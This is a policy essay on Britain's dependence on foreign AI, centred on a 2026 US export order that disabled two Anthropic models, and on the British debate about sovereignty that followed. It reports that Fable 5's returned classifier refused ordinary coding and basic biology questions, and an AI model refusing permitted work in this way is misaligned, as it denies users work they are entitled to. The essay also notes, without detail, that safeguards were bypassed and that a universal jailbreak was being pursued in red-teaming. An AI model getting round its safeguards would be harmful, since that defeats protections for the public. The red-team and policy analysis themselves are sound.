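Seven months before the hardware plan, the Cambridge brief had argued that Britain was paying for the supply of AI while doing little about demand. The brief drew on discussions with people from universities, industry, civil society and government. Suppose a start-up uses public compute to build a good system for drafting discharge letters, but the hospital buys Microsoft's because it already has a contract and nobody has told it to consider where the technology comes from. The start-up has no large customer to show investors, so it sells itself to a foreign company or moves to a country where people will buy from it. The taxpayer has paid for the research and goes on paying the American supplier. The brief's real example is Tract, a start-up that closed after two years and whose founders blamed a British market that was "too small, fragmented, and resistant to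 change".

The paper adds that a country cannot build AI capability and then store it for an emergency, because models go out of date and researchers who never see their work in use lose touch with what users need. It therefore calls for the government to act as an "anchor customer", a large and dependable early buyer, and to consider whether each purchase would build British capability or deepen dependence. It also calls for partnerships with foreign developers to include joint development and knowledge transfer.

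This convincingly explains why start-ups leave, but it is less convincing as a remedy for a switch-off. The brief counts applications among Britain's strengths and foundation models among its weaknesses. Many British AI companies sell software that sends its requests to an American model. A hospital that bought such software would be supporting British industry, but would still have lost its letters on 12 June if the software used Fable 5. Public buyers would have to ask which model the software uses and whether another could replace it, as well as who the supplier is.

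The government was slow to take up even the simpler version. Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* records a Lords exchange on 1 June 2026 in which the minister replied that public bodies do not choose or exclude suppliers purely by nationality, and that officials were still working out how the state could be an early customer for the fund's companies. The advance order for chips was the main exception. A wider exception came after the US order, with the scheme described in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the scheme's first two winners in December.

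### What the plans would have protected

By June 2026 the government had done the most about the dangers that would take effect most slowly. Britain could run a model on publicly owned supercomputers if a cloud company withdrew, but they don't have enough capacity for the whole public sector, and part of the AI Research Resource's growth is to come from rented cloud capacity. The hardware plan may ease the dependence on foreign chip designs in the 2030s. It also does a little about the problem of missing software updates by supporting CHERI, a British technology that builds protection against some common kinds of attack into the processor. If updates stopped, a machine with such a chip would be safer for a while than one without it.

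By mid-2026, a British hospital was still about as exposed as it had been in January 2025 to the sudden loss of an AI model if the provider closed its account, withdrew the model or received an order from its government. None of these plans paid for a general-purpose model that public services could switch to, or required them to keep a downloaded one ready. Clifford came closest when he recommended that public bodies build their AI systems from standard, interchangeable parts. His main concerns were cost and outdated technology, but systems built this way can also switch models quickly.

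Such measures are cheap compared with a supercomputer. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told SC Media UK that businesses can get considerable "operational sovereignty" from open-weight models, smaller specialist models and systems that can move between providers, but would remain strategically dependent for as long as foreign companies controlled the most capable models. The government's plans mainly addressed strategic dependence, the harder problem. Operational sovereignty would have required finding out which public services relied on which models, and in November 2025 the Cambridge team could find no clear process in government for doing so.

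## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline, June 2026

Claude Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when a US government order took it offline, so few British organisations can have come to depend on it. Anthropic released it on Tuesday 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 can find software flaws and work out how to exploit them better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted companies and agencies, through Project Glasswing, so they could repair their own systems. Everyone else got Fable 5, which had extra safeguards to keep users away from those abilities. The most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block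 many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error.

The US government was already uneasy about these models. Selected partners had been using an early version, Mythos Preview, since April. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power.

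The order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June and required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Four days later, a peer told the House of Lords that Anthropic had under 90 minutes to comply, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. They also disappeared from Amazon's cloud and the other large cloud services, as the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* noted that weekend. Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, its latest before Fable, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The order did not cover other companies' models.

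Access came back in stages. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were all American, and Bove (2026) put their number at over 100 in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | All customers | Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Selected American companies and federal agencies |
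| 1 July | All customers, though those on outside clouds waited a little longer | Selected American organisations, with some foreign ones following by mid-July |

### How an export control reached a hosted service

American export controls mostly concern goods such as advanced chips, but they also cover "technology", which includes the information needed to develop or use a controlled item. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. To avoid the delay of making a general rule, it can send a single company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the June letter as the first known use of export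 controls on a particular frontier model.

Under US law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. If an Indian engineer on a work visa in California is given the design of a controlled chip, the law treats this as an export to India, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". American citizens and permanent residents are exempt, but the June order applied to a British researcher on a work visa at Anthropic's San Francisco offices as well as to a hospital in Leeds.

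The deemed-export rule applies when someone "releases" technology to a foreigner, and it is doubtful whether a company does this by answering questions over the internet. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might claim to control:

- The weights are the clearest case, since whoever has them has the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly anyone else.
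- Some of the model's answers might count as technology, if they contained what an attacker needed to build a cyberweapon. A discharge letter would not.
- Any use of the running model is the broadest claim and the weakest. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over a network. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if they already applied.

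Rozenshtein, a law professor who once advised the Justice Department on national security, still thought the government had a plausible case if it could show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep dangerous answers from foreign users. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. A Fable user never sees the model's weights or code, and BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from one to something like its source code.

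In the letter, Commerce also cited a section on military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to every foreigner. The Biden administration had created a firmer legal basis by adding model weights to the list of controlled items, but Trump's officials rescinded that rule a few months later, in May 2025.

An export lawyer defended the government in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that the system is designed to let officials with very broad powers stop an export first and argue about the technical merits afterwards. This is a good reason to act quickly, but it doesn't show that the law covers hosted services. On that question the Harvard essay has the stronger argument, at least as it applies to ordinary users. The legal question made no difference to them in June, because Anthropic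 complied within hours and the first lawsuit, from a legal software company called Legion, came on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the order.

Checking passports when customers opened accounts would not have been enough to separate Americans from foreigners. Greenberg Traurig points out that many requests reach a model through other companies' software. If a Canadian working in Ohio for an American firm uses the firm's sales tool, which sends requests to Fable 5, each request could be a deemed export, but Anthropic would see only the firm's account.

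City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a report that the administration originally aimed to make Anthropic withdraw both models altogether while officials assessed them. If so, the order was meant to cut off Americans as well, and export law was simply the quickest way to do it.

### The reported flaw and the suspicion of politics

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, until recently the White House AI adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but the company refused. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Bove also mentions a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

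Anthropic replied on 12 June that officials had described the evidence only verbally, and that the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known. After reviewing the report with the government and Amazon for two weeks, it said that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It argued that the standard used to justify the order, if applied generally, would stop nearly every new frontier model. More than 80 security specialists, from companies including Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the curbs. According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, the signatories thought the ban made it harder to find and repair software flaws, and saw Anthropic's models as only a small advance on rivals such as China's Kimi, which anyone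 could still use.

But work in Britain gave another reason to worry about the safeguards. On the day of the launch, the head of AISI's red team, which tries to defeat models' safeguards, said colleagues had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5, The Stack reported. A universal jailbreak opens up a wide range of forbidden abilities, whereas Anthropic considered the one in Amazon's report narrow. Anthropic said no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, which is consistent with AISI's account but sounds more comforting than it should. If American officials knew of AISI's work, they had better grounds for concern than Amazon's report alone.

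Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the order before a congressional committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not, as a member of Congress had suggested, on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). He also said BIS had not needed to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments, as it does for a licence application, and that assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the versions of Fable's safeguards from before and after the order and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it's unclear which evaluation Kessler meant.

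Many people suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the order. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for "any lawful purpose" without exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In March Anthropic became the first American firm that the Pentagon had declared a "supply chain risk", and it sued. Sacks had called the company "woke". Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, responded to the June order by writing that "every passing day" proved it was right to have thrown Anthropic out. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to put export controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

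Two weeks later, however, the administration asked OpenAI, with which it was on better terms, to hold back its own new model. So concern about these abilities was not just a pretext for attacking Anthropic. OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order, but this may not have been favouritism, because according to Sacks, Anthropic had also received a request and turned it down. Anthropic's marketing may also have played a part. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted by Kahn, thought a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it. Most likely, officials were worried about security and also reluctant to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, couldn't tell which motive was behind the order, but called it "cartoonish" either way.

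### The terms on which the models returned

Anthropic's executives met Commerce officials in Washington on Monday 15 June but reached no deal. Lutnick joined part of the talks from the G7 summit in France. The controls ended on 30 June. Lutnick's letter that day, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), said that a licence was "no longer required", including for deemed exports. This contradicts SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, which says Fable 5 returned under a "nationality-verification regime". Anthropic's account mentions no such checks, and they would have had nothing to enforce once foreigners no longer needed a licence.

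According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick also kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed, and the second condition is so loose that it hardly limits the government.

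In its own, more detailed list of commitments, Anthropic promised American officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It also offered engineers to work beside the testers, compute for government research, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A jailbreak would score high if it gave attackers abilities they could not get from existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, needed little skill to use, and was easy to find out about. An agreed scale might have settled the June argument in days, or at least narrowed it. Anthropic also wanted binding rules that applied equally to every developer.

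Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. It does so in more than 99% of cases but also stops more innocent requests during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reported that within days some users complained that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology. Anthropic said it would work on telling misuse from legitimate requests. Customers in Britain therefore got back a model that a foreign government had helped to alter, in negotiations that did not include Britain. The change was probably minor for most of them, but a hospital that had tested its software on Fable 5 in the second week of June would have had to test it again in July.

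### What British users lost

No measured British loss is on record. Narayan, the AI minister, said that week that "the most advanced AI in the world was cut off for everyone in Britain", which was true of these two models, but ministers named no service that had failed. In the Lords on 16 June, a minister said only that the government was "in touch with the US Government" and watching the situation. Three weeks later, in the evidence session published as *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee reminded Narayan that the United States had "delayed our access". Narayan answered with a strategy for securing chips and building leverage, but did not say what damage the order had done. The government may not have known, because it had done little to find out which public services relied on which models.

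The Next Web makes the strongest claim of harm. It says that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and found their tools disabled, but it names none of them. Some companies had started building on the model, as the University of Bristol also says. The claim about hospitals is less likely, because few can approve new software in three days.

It is more believable that an organisation came to depend on so new a model by accident. Mayur Upadhyaya, the chief executive of a technology firm, told SC Magazine UK that he and the British head of a large cloud company had discussed how common it was for organisations to set automated processes to use the newest Anthropic model. These processes switched to Fable 5 when it came out and stopped when it went offline, without warning the people who relied on them. The story is second-hand and includes no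 figures, but Greenberg Traurig warned its clients about similar set-ups. An organisation can easily avoid the problem by setting its software to use a specific model and a specific backup.

Most British banks never had Mythos, the model in question. In April, Anthropic's UK head said financial institutions there would get it within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Three months later, Harriet Rees, a Starling Bank executive whom the Treasury had appointed as an "AI champion", said in Seers's *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that only a very small number of banks in Britain had it, mainly the British arms of American lenders. The same month, the chief executive of one of Britain's largest banks said the big lenders still had no date for getting it.

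So the June order took no access away from most British banks, but it prolonged a wait for Mythos that began when Anthropic chose its partners. JPMorgan, an American competitor, had been able to use Mythos to search its systems for flaws since April. Whether this left British banks less safe depends on what attackers had by then, and nobody has published an estimate. *UK financial regulators’ tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that British financial regulators sharpened their warnings about AI after the cut-off.

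AISI had finished testing both models before they went on sale, so the order did not affect those tests, but it may have interrupted later work. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) lists foreign safety institutes and cyber defenders in allied countries among those the American restrictions shut out, and the June order made no exception for them. Ministers told Parliament about AISI's earlier access but did not say whether its staff could still use the models after 12 June. The European Union negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days.

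Keir Starmer's government spent the first weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption. According to a Telegraph report relayed by City AM, one source said there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain, and American officials thought they were more likely to lift the order for everyone. This is roughly what happened with Fable 5, which British and American customers got back on the same day. But Washington's first exceptions for Mythos 5, on 26 June, covered only American organisations, and British banks and security teams with an equally good use for the model had to wait.

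### American control over releases since June

The executive order of 2 June rules out any mandatory licensing of new models. In the weeks around its signing, the White House reportedly cut the government testing period from 90 days to 30 after lobbying. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that the test for which models the order covers is classified. Outsiders therefore cannot tell in advance whether a given model is covered.

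On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned to open the model to everyone that day but held back at the White House's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news", and the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration gave the general launch what Axios called a "green light". British users waited at least twelve days longer for GPT-5.6 because of a request that OpenAI was formally free to refuse.

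In mid-July CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could have early access to new frontier models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided for themselves. The report, which ChinaTechNews reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed sources. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve companies' releases. Asked in Congress what would happen if the next developer declined to come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

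The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by Adam Conner, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner's think tank is left-leaning and critical of Trump, but a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion on 26 June. Conner concedes that another administration might have restricted Mythos too, and that a president may need the power to do so for a limited time. He objects to a power with no published standards, no duty to disclose its use, and no way to challenge it in court.

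"Licensing" is a fair description of how GPT-5.6 was released, though applicants for an ordinary licence can usually read the rules and appeal against a refusal. British buyers also have no published rules to help them judge whether next year's model will be available on time, or at all.

Conner returned to the subject in October with *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare that lists what the public still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing a model with other governments. The second question matters a good deal to AISI. On 1 September Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, although American testers had access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left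 AISI out of pre-release testing, and British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism among American developers.

Anthropic's June promise to agree protocols for future models with Washington might be the reason, but this is a guess. A general ban on sharing seems unlikely, because AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier. The framework might explain it, but the administration had not published it when Conner wrote in mid-October.

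## The British debate over dependence, July to early October 2026

Fable 5 was back on sale by the week of 6 July, but British customers were still waiting for GPT-5.6. Information Matters' newsletter *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026) reported that Parliament, the Bank of England and the National Cyber Security Centre all drew attention that week to Britain's dependence on foreign technology.

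### What MPs made of the June order

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published Parliament's warning in *Science diplomacy* (2026) on 7 July. The committee had begun its inquiry in April 2025 and chose to focus on health, quantum technology and space rather than AI, so its warning about AI relies heavily on events in June.

The MPs criticised the government's idea of sovereignty as leverage, which Narayan had put to the Commons in March. Under this approach, Britain doesn't need to own every part of a technology if other countries need something from Britain in return. According to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, the committee thought the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had exposed its shortcomings. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said that leverage "may not be sufficient" and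 that Britain risked having its access cut off "at the whim of its partners".

In June, British users lost access to the models before their government could bargain, and its lobbying afterwards won no exemption. But the order was not aimed at Britain and lasted less than three weeks, so it is weak evidence of how much leverage would achieve in a long dispute that targeted Britain.

On 9 July Onwurah told the Commons that the American ban was a "watershed moment" which proved "there is actually a kill switch", according to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). Her committee wanted ministers to define technological sovereignty, identify the main dependencies in their supply chains, and use the results to decide what to fund and buy. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* points out that the committee did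 not conclude that Britain should build every part of AI itself. Onwurah still saw some use in the old "own-collaborate-access" framework but said the government applied it at too high a level to guide decisions.

The day before, Kendall had told the committee that she would like Britain to have sovereign capability in frontier models, chips and compute. Onwurah welcomed this as the kind of clarity businesses needed. Kendall's goal went further than her hardware plan, published a month earlier, which contained no money to train a frontier model.

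Ministers had refused to list the country's sovereign capabilities on national security grounds, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Onwurah replied that China and Russia "probably know our weaknesses quite well", while British start-ups did not know what their own government wanted from them. She is right about start-ups, which can't plan to meet needs the government keeps secret. The government has a better case for secrecy over dependencies, because a table showing which power company relies on which model would help an attacker. It could publish what it intends to buy and keep the details of those dependencies secret.

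### Computers in Britain under foreign control

University of Oxford researchers had briefed MPs the day before the committee published. They estimated that Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). On those estimates, Britain controls roughly one-fortieth of the AI computing capacity it hosts.

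Amro Awad, an electrical engineer in the group, explained that foreign cloud companies run most of these machines through a "control plane", the software that manages who can log in, which programs start and which machines they run on. If the company operating it withdrew access, a technician standing beside a powered-on server in Slough could be unable to run anything on it. The British government could seize the building, but it would then have to wipe the machines and install its own software, which might take weeks even with the right staff.

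The 0.1% figure is less alarming than it sounds because in an emergency Britain would need only enough compute for the services that cannot wait, rather than enough to replace all the AI in use.

The Oxford group proposed that Britain bring the computing power for critical national functions under its own control. It also wanted Britain to develop advanced AI with other "middle powers", such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, through a consortium modelled on the CERN physics laboratory and the aircraft maker Airbus. The researchers doubted that any of these countries could reach the frontier of AI alone.

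A consortium would spread the cost, but Britain could fall out with its new partners. The members could deal with this risk by agreeing at the start that each would hold a copy of the finished weights. Producing a model would take years, and the members would still have to buy most of their chips from American designers. The first proposal is less exciting, but Britain could start on it much sooner.

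Peers took up the wider subject later in July, when Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, tabled a motion for debate on the 23rd. A briefing for that debate by the House of Lords Library (2026) contrasted the strategic risks of relying on overseas providers with the view that complete digital sovereignty is unrealistic. People who held that view wanted international collaboration and more use of open technologies. The two positions overlap, since an open-weight model running on a British machine would suit both.

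Another complaint that month concerned the US CLOUD Act. Computer Weekly reported that a British cloud provider had told Parliament that the act lets American authorities request data from companies under US jurisdiction, wherever they store it, and that the companies have no legal duty to tell their customers. This is a serious worry for a hospital, but a different one from losing access to a model. Encrypting stored records with keys that only the hospital holds would help protect them but would not keep Fable 5 running.

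### The Council for Science and Technology's advice

The Council for Science and Technology also wrote to Narayan in July, but the government did not publish the letter until 19 October, nine days after Williamson's interview appeared. Most people in the late-summer debate therefore had not seen the advice that ministers already had.

The Council defines AI sovereignty as having enough influence to capture economic and public value and to stay resilient under pressure, although a policy can easily deliver one without the other. In November 2025, the University of Cambridge brief had used a similar test, whether Britain could still make strategic choices about AI, and its answer was "not yet". A country that buys most of its AI abroad could meet both definitions.

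Its main warning was that without urgent action Britain would become a "high-value AI customer" with little say in the technology. This is mostly an economic problem, in which British hospitals and banks pay rising bills to American companies while the profits, skilled jobs and design decisions go elsewhere. The warning fits the June order less well. Anthropic presumably wanted to keep its British customers, especially the high-value ones, but cut them off because the US government told it to.

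The Council made four recommendations, which Koopman and EconoTimes summarise in slightly different ways:

- The government should map Britain's AI infrastructure and the businesses and institutions around it, so that it knows what the country has and lacks.
- One official should coordinate decisions about investment in AI capability.
- Britain should invest in skills, research, access to data and public trust.
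- It should develop selected kinds of AI at home and test British models in public services, including healthcare and national security, while keeping trusted access to the leading foreign ones.

The first is the cheapest and would have been the most useful on 12 June, if the map had shown which services depend on which models as well as where the data centres are. The second soon became more urgent. By 21 July the new Burnham government had abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and split its work among the Cabinet Office, the culture department and an enlarged business department. Narayan moved to the Cabinet Office. A start-up that wanted public compute, a government contract and an answer about regulation might now have to deal with three departments.

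The Council for Science and Technology was interested in home-grown technology before the June order. Its *Building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025), sent to ministers that July, made six recommendations on training, finance and infrastructure for British chip designers. The newer advice extended this interest from chips to AI models. The Council suggested setting aside time on the national supercomputers to support the trials in public services. The trials would start to address the shortage of customers that the Cambridge team had complained about, and would also show whether a British model could draft a discharge letter safely.

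The Council also suggested that ministers consider the Alan Turing Institute's proposal for an open-source British model. "Open-source" usually means more than "open-weight", because a fully open-source release also includes the code and enough information about the training text for outsiders to see how the developer made the model. Journalists and officials often use the terms interchangeably, so it is unclear from the label alone how much the institute would publish.

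The Council's letter shows that Williamson's institute had put forward a model of its own by July, more than two months before he told the Guardian that Britain needed AI it could control. CETaS, the institute's security research centre, then published a paper on sovereignty in early September. The interview was thus part of a case the institute was already making to ministers. The Council, which has no stake in the institute's budget, had thought the proposal worth considering, though that is a modest endorsement.

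### What the technology industry wanted

The trade association techUK joined the debate on 8 September with a plan called "Confident Sovereignty". techUK wanted the government to define digital sovereignty by who controls a technology rather than by the supplier's nationality, according to MLex's *Define digital sovereignty around control, UK industry group says* (2026). It also wanted public buyers to insist on interoperability, meaning that one product can work with or replace another.

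This definition suits techUK, whose members include American technology companies that would lose public contracts under a rule based on nationality. It is also quite good, but an American company that promises to leave control with its British customer may be unable to keep that promise under an order like the one in June. techUK's test works only if officials ask what would still run if the supplier stopped cooperating.

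At the end of the month, executives made a larger request in an open letter to Burnham and Narayan, asking for at least £20 billion over five years for sovereign AI. *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) lists Cosine, PA Consulting, BT, Telefónica Tech, Leonardo, HPE, Kainos and Sopra Steria among the signatories. They wanted the support to come as public investment, co-investment with companies, and procurement guarantees, which are state promises to buy a certain amount.

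Most of the support would go on compute, electricity, data centres and networks for the government, the armed forces, universities and important industries. The executives also asked for financial backing for models developed under British leadership, a fast route for urgent purchases of sovereign AI, and changes to planning and energy policy.

The £20 billion works out at £4 billion a year. The total was forty times the £500 million Sovereign AI fund launched in April (Global Government Forum, *Governments of UK and Canada announce plans to secure AI sovereignty*, 2026) and ten times the most that the Compute Roadmap had promised. However, some of it would be guarantees that cost the Treasury nothing extra if it was going to buy the services anyway.

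The signatories stood to gain a good deal, to judge from what they sell:

| Signatory | What it sells | Which part of the £20 billion could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| HPE | Supercomputers and servers | Compute |
| BT | Telecoms networks | Network infrastructure |
| Cosine | Coding models that run on the customer's machines | Model development and fast-track purchases |
| Leonardo | Defence electronics and aircraft | Military systems |
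| PA Consulting, Kainos, Sopra Steria, Telefónica Tech | Consultancy and IT services | Contracts to install and run the systems |

At least four of the eight are foreign or foreign-owned: HPE is American, Leonardo Italian, Sopra Steria French and Telefónica Tech Spanish. So the letter's idea of sovereign AI must be closer to techUK's than to one based on British ownership. HPE is the awkward case because the US government could order it to stop supplying parts and software updates, although a supercomputer it had already installed would keep running.

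The signatories could still be right. Companies that build data centres know better than most how long a grid connection takes, and several signatories are large users of AI as well as sellers. But their interest is a reason to look hard at the procurement guarantees. A supplier that knows the state must buy has less reason to make its product as good as the foreign one, and doctors will find ways to avoid software that wastes their time.

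They had also not agreed on what Britain lacks. In May, Fowler, a data scientist at Kainos, had seen little value in adding a British foundation model to the many that already exist. Four months later, Kainos signed a letter asking for money to develop British-led models. The company's leaders may have disagreed with him, the June order may have changed minds, or Kainos may have supported the rest of the letter enough to sign it anyway.

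Even the full £20 billion would not by itself have protected a hospital from the effects of a switch-off. The hospital's software would still need a model to run on the new computers, and someone would have to test that model on discharge letters before the switch-off.

### The dispute over a British kill switch

In early July "kill switch" meant America's power to cut others off. Onwurah used it that way, as did Adshead (2026) in *Data dive*. In September British politicians began using it to mean nearly the opposite, a power for Britain to shut down AI that had become dangerous. The peers who wanted this power feared that nobody in Britain would be able to switch off a system that was doing harm. Williamson's concern, as Stan reported it, was closer to the July meaning. He feared that someone abroad would switch off a system Britain needed.

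Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who had criticised the Turing's management, proposed the power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He called it a "vital safety net" for stopping a "runaway system" before it could compromise critical infrastructure (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). He also wanted the government to be able to shut down data centres that threatened national security.

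On Friday 11 September, the Cabinet Office rejected a call for an AI "kill switch". Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, quotes its answer that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". The government objected that blocking a model in Britain would not stop it from running elsewhere.

How strong that objection is depends on where the dangerous system runs.

| Where the system runs | What a British order could do |
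|---|---|
| In a British data centre | Stop it, by ordering the operator to shut it down or by cutting the power |
| In a foreign data centre, with British customers | Block British use, while the system keeps running for everyone else |
| In a foreign data centre, attacking British networks | Very little to the system itself; the networks under attack could disconnect |
| On many private machines, as a downloaded copy | Stop the copies that officials can find in Britain |

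If the Oxford estimate is right, about 96% of the world's AI compute is in other countries, so the government's objection would apply to most systems that might attack Britain. The objection does not answer the case in the first row. An AI agent that manages part of an electricity network from a data centre in Wales could go wrong, and an order to shut it down would be useful. Whether ministers need a new law for this depends on what emergency powers they already have over power companies and data centres. A government that opposes the amendment should be able to explain what those powers are.

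Britain has no large AI developer of its own, which leaves it exposed to other governments' orders and makes its own orders fairly weak. It could not do to any frontier model what Washington did to Fable 5. A British frontier company would change both, but its foreign customers would then have the same reason to worry about London that Williamson has to worry about Washington. If the Turing published an open-weight model, Britain would have a copy that others could not turn off, but so would anyone else who downloaded it.

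Kelly's article included the criticism that a kill switch "only solves half the problem", because British companies also needed to rely less on foreign technology. If ministers ordered a dangerous model offline, every hospital and bank that used it would lose it at once, just as they would under an American order. A government that wants to be able to use a kill switch without doing great damage therefore also needs fallback models.

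The rejection may not have been final. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business and science committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The letter was about AI regulation in general and did not mention a kill switch, and ministers often use such wording about measures they have no plans to take. Byrne's committee planned to hold a hearing on trust and AI security when Parliament returned, and Narayan agreed to meet its members in October.

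## Williamson's interview of 10 October 2026 and the case for and against it

The Alan Turing Institute had proposed a British model to ministers by July. In an October interview with Dan Milmo of the Guardian, Williamson argued for AI that Britain controls. According to Stan's report on the interview for The Next Web, Williamson said that political and commercial pressures meant Britain "may not have access in all the circumstances when we want it", and that it should have some AI it can use without anyone's permission. He accepted that the institute could not match the budgets of the big AI laboratories, but thought it could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups and be ambitious "without trying to copy what frontier labs are doing". The institute's main focus would now be national resilience, including guarding critical systems and spotting state-backed disinformation.

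The Next Web's headline, that the UK "can't rely on AI that could be switched off", is broader than what Williamson said. He objected to depending *solely* on such systems. A hospital that drafts its letters with Fable 5 and keeps a downloaded model ready for emergencies would satisfy him, but it would have to give up Fable 5 if it followed the headline.

His sentence doesn't contain the word "foreign" either, although the article around it does. A hospital using a model hosted by a British start-up could lose access if the start-up went bankrupt, and it would be as badly affected as if the US government had ordered the cut-off.

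### The argument in steps

Williamson was giving an interview and did not set out a formal argument, but his remarks fit together roughly like this:

1. Defence, national security, critical infrastructure and healthcare now use AI so much that losing it could do serious harm.
2. Companies and governments outside Britain's control can withdraw much of that AI, and sometimes will.
3. Other suppliers, or agreements with other governments, would not always fill the gap in time.
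4. Britain should therefore have some AI that it can use without anyone's permission.
5. Smaller, nationally owned models are a good way to get it, and the institute could build them.

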